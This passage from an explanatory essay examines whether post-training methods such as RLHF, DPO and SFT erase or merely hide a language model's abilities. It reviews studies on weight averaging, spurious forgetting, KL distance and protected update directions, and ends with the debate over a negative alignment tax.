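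The researchers then averaged one part of the language model at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and reading comprehension, including in models trained with DPO and PPO. This matches the theory, though a proof about a one-layer classifier is only a rough guide to a language model.

Their full method divides the model into three parts and chooses a separate ratio for each. It holds the average ratio fixed and picks the combination that best reproduces high-reward answers from the RLHF model, so it needs no examples of translation or reading to protect those skills. Dividing the model into six or nine parts raised the reward but lowered reading scores, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

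Lin and colleagues checked the result on larger models by applying the method to two public models already trained with DPO, one built on Mistral-7B and the other on Google's Gemma-7B. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to a reference answer.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based, after DPO | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
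| The same, after averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Gemma-based, after DPO | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| The same, after averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains are small. The comparison omits the scores from before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance the method recovered. The researchers say their method reduced the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B but didn't eliminate it. Still, partly undoing the training made the model better at reading and translation and also at writing answers that people like, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must lose those abilities to write such answers.

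### Abilities that the model still has

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) explain some forgetting as a change in which task a model infers from its prompt. A fine-tuned model might treat every prompt as an example of its new task, even when it could still do the old one. If so, a prompt that makes the old task clearer should help. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that Kotha and colleagues restored lost capabilities by changing the prompt. The explanation also fits InstructGPT's SFT model, whose DROP score returned to GPT-3's level when the prompt included four worked examples.

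Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with an invented dataset. They found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt how a model applies its knowledge to old tasks while leaving the knowledge intact. Freezing the early layers during training substantially reduced the problem in four settings. Lin and colleagues also got their best results by protecting the early layers, though with a different method.

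Palit and colleagues examined how facts become hidden. They trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on documents about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages. They also tracked the model's recall of real facts it already knew. This recall collapsed when the model had learned almost nothing about the invented people. It recovered as the model learned the new facts, although the training data contained none of the old ones, and then declined slowly.

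In a small model trained from scratch, they could separate the collapse from the slow decline. For each old fact $a$, they split the change in the model's raw scores for possible answers into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

$c(t)$ is the average change across old facts of the same type, such as people's home towns, and $v_a(t)$ is the change specific to one fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ eliminated the collapse. Early training had pushed the model towards the new answers on every question, so they outscored the old answers even though the model still ranked the old answers correctly relative to one another. The slow decline came from $v_a(t)$, which built up fact by fact and did lasting damage.

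OLMo answers too many kinds of prompt for a simple average to work, so the researchers edited its weights. They removed the largest direction from the change that training had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size restored none. Removing the largest direction worked even after training on real products and their manufacturers, where the old facts had never recovered by themselves.

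This experiment used SFT on facts, not RLHF, and tested only one pretrained model. Training a model towards a single style pushes all its answers in the same direction, so it might mostly hide abilities rather than erase them. Researchers could test this by making the same edit to a model trained to sound warm and checking whether its factual accuracy returns.

### Recalling knowledge by a better route

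Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge by giving the model a method for finding it. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models what medical codes mean, such as 57.95, which refers to replacing a urinary catheter. An ordinary assistant often guesses at once, whereas a reasoning model tends to recall the relevant chapter, then the range of codes, then the code itself.

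The researchers wrote a prompt telling models to work through the hierarchy in this way. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy, based on a majority vote over three answers.

| Model family | Assistant, direct question | Assistant, guided | Reasoning model, direct question | Reasoning model, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1% | 71.7% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 77.4% |
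| Kimi-K2 | 59.5% | 75.0% | 83.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.8% | 40.6% | 40.0% | 42.1% |

The prompt closed most of the gap between the assistants and the reasoning models, so the assistants already contained much of the knowledge they had seemed to lack. Some of the gain came from writing more before answering. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for a free-form explanation, without mentioning the hierarchy, it scored 63.2%, about halfway between its other two scores.

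These public models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on two Qwen assistants. They trained the assistants on questions about obscure facts that the models had probably never seen, then tested them on common facts that the models had probably seen but failed to recall in three attempts. The two sets of questions covered different kinds of relation, so the training could not teach the test answers.

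After reinforcement learning, the smaller assistant answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly and the larger one 7.05%. After supervised fine-tuning on the same facts, they answered only 0.96% and 0.64% correctly. The difference came mostly from repeatedly training on fresh answers from the current model. The smaller assistant reached 2.4% when it trained on a fixed set of its own correct answers, but 9.62% when it kept generating new ones as it learned, even without a penalty for wrong answers.

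The models still couldn't recall about 90% of the test facts, either because they didn't know them or because this training wasn't enough to recover them. The experiment does show that reinforcement learning can make facts a model already knows easier to recall. It can't show whether RLHF had made them harder to recall, because the training rewarded correctness and both models had already been through post-training.

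### Why training on a model's own answers forgets less

Training a model on its own answers also seems to preserve what it can already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, and its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after SFT, most sharply when the new task was maths.

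They found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model had moved on the new task alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model after it. A curve based on this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It accounted for 96% in an image-recognition experiment small enough to train many networks to completion. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 58% at best.

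The image task shows why the training method matters. The network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. Suppose it sees an even digit and gives "4" a probability of 50%, "8" 20%, "0" 10%, and the odd digits 20% in total. Reinforcement learning can drop the odd digits and rescale the rest to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. SFT that labels every even digit "0" must move all the probability to an answer that had only 10%. Both give perfect accuracy, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is $\ln(1/0.8)\approx 0.22$ for reinforcement learning and $\ln(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$ for SFT.

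Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model. The proof uses $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$ as its distance, as do the figures in this example, rather than $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi]$. In the image experiment, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$ predicted forgetting nearly as well as $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi]$ did, accounting for 93% of the variation.

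SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its examples are close to what the model would already produce. When the researchers calculated the ideal labels for the image task, SFT on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself.

If the same holds for human preferences, the SFT stage is more likely to cause forgetting than the reinforcement learning that follows. InstructGPT's losses on DROP without worked examples fit this pattern, but its losses on SQuAD do not. Experiments with DPO may also overstate the damage from ordinary RLHF, because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a related method, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Lin and colleagues got a better trade-off from training on the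 model's own best answers than from DPO, though they warn that the comparison isn't quite fair.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the further training on a new task moves a model, the more it damages performance on old ones. This seems to conflict with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that even a very strong KL penalty did not restore lost scores. One explanation is that the penalty measured distance from the model after SFT, so it could not undo changes SFT had made. Shenfeld and colleagues measured distance from the model before any of the new training. They say they still don't know why moving further causes more damage, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

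### Steering updates away from general skills

Another approach changes the direction of each training step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained assistants to refuse harmful requests while trying to preserve their other abilities. At regular intervals, they used small sets of general examples to find directions in which changing the weights would affect helpfulness or truthfulness. They then removed those directions from each safety update $g$:

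$$\tilde g = g-\sum_j (g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

The protected directions $u_j$ have length one and are at right angles to one another. Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety update is $(3,4)$, and changing the first weight would affect general skills. The protected direction is then $(1,0)$, so the method changes the update to $(0,4)$. The model still learns from the safety example, but its first weight doesn't change. This protects general skills only approximately, because the directions that affect them shift as the model changes.

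The researchers trained Llama and Qwen assistants with SFT followed by DPO on 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well it follows instructions.

| Method | Llama 8B: StrongReject | Llama 8B: IFEval | Qwen 7B: StrongReject | Qwen 7B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 95.5 | 51.9 |
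| With averaged weights | 83.3 | 62.1 | 73.4 | 60.4 |
| With general examples mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| With protected directions | 94.5 | 57.7 | 97.1 | 64.0 |

Protecting general directions prevented about 60% of Llama's loss on IFEval and nearly all of Qwen's, while keeping most or all of the safety gain. Averaging preserved more of Llama's IFEval score but lost much more of the safety gain. Qwen's MMLU score, however, fell further with protected directions (from 73.5 to 70.6) than with ordinary safety training (from 73.5 to 72.1).

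Sun and colleagues also report an "average gain" over ten tests, which for Llama rose from 19.74% to 32.98%. This figure is misleading because it averages relative changes. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama scored 1.90% before safety training, 0.28% after ordinary training and 3.28% with protected directions. The three-point difference between the two training methods adds 15.8 points to the average gain, more than the reported improvement. The IFEval results are better evidence that the method works.

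### The case for a negative alignment tax

If post-training makes hidden abilities easier to use, it may improve a model overall. The essay *the case for a negative alignment tax*, published on the forum LessWrong, argues that some alignment methods make a model more capable. It points out that GPT-4 is much more useful than its base model, and that leading developers have adopted RLHF because they need it to compete, probably not because they fear AI catastrophe.

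InstructGPT's results support the practical part of this argument. The model gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA far more often than GPT-3 did, and the contractors preferred its answers even when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt. For someone who wants a usable answer to an ordinary request, RLHF improved the model.

One commenter on the essay objected that usefulness and alignment are nearly the same thing here, since a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. Another doubted that the harmlessness part of RLHF contributed to the gain, and expected that rewarding helpfulness alone would improve capabilities at least as much. The distinction matters because a single RLHF run can combine training in following instructions, which helps capabilities, with training in caution, which hurts them. Making a model safer can also reduce its capabilities at other stages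 of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding alignment training to pretraining lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, although MMLU and IFEval scores hardly changed.

The first commenter also described what a positive tax would look like. The base model would be hard to work with but, with the right prompt and some luck, would sometimes show great competence, while the RLHF model would reliably produce novice-level work. A comparison based on one attempt with a plain prompt would miss this difference. Bai and colleagues' "alignment bonus" shows how much the method of comparison matters, because the bonus disappeared once both models were given worked examples.

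Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 programming problems. After training, it always solves 50 of them and never solves the others. A user who asks once about each problem gets 10 correct programs on average from the base model and 50 from the trained one, so the tax is strongly negative. But a developer who can test 64 attempts at each problem would solve almost all 100 with the base model and still only 50 with the trained one. For that developer the tax is large and positive, unless a better prompt or brief retraining gets the trained model to solve the other 50.
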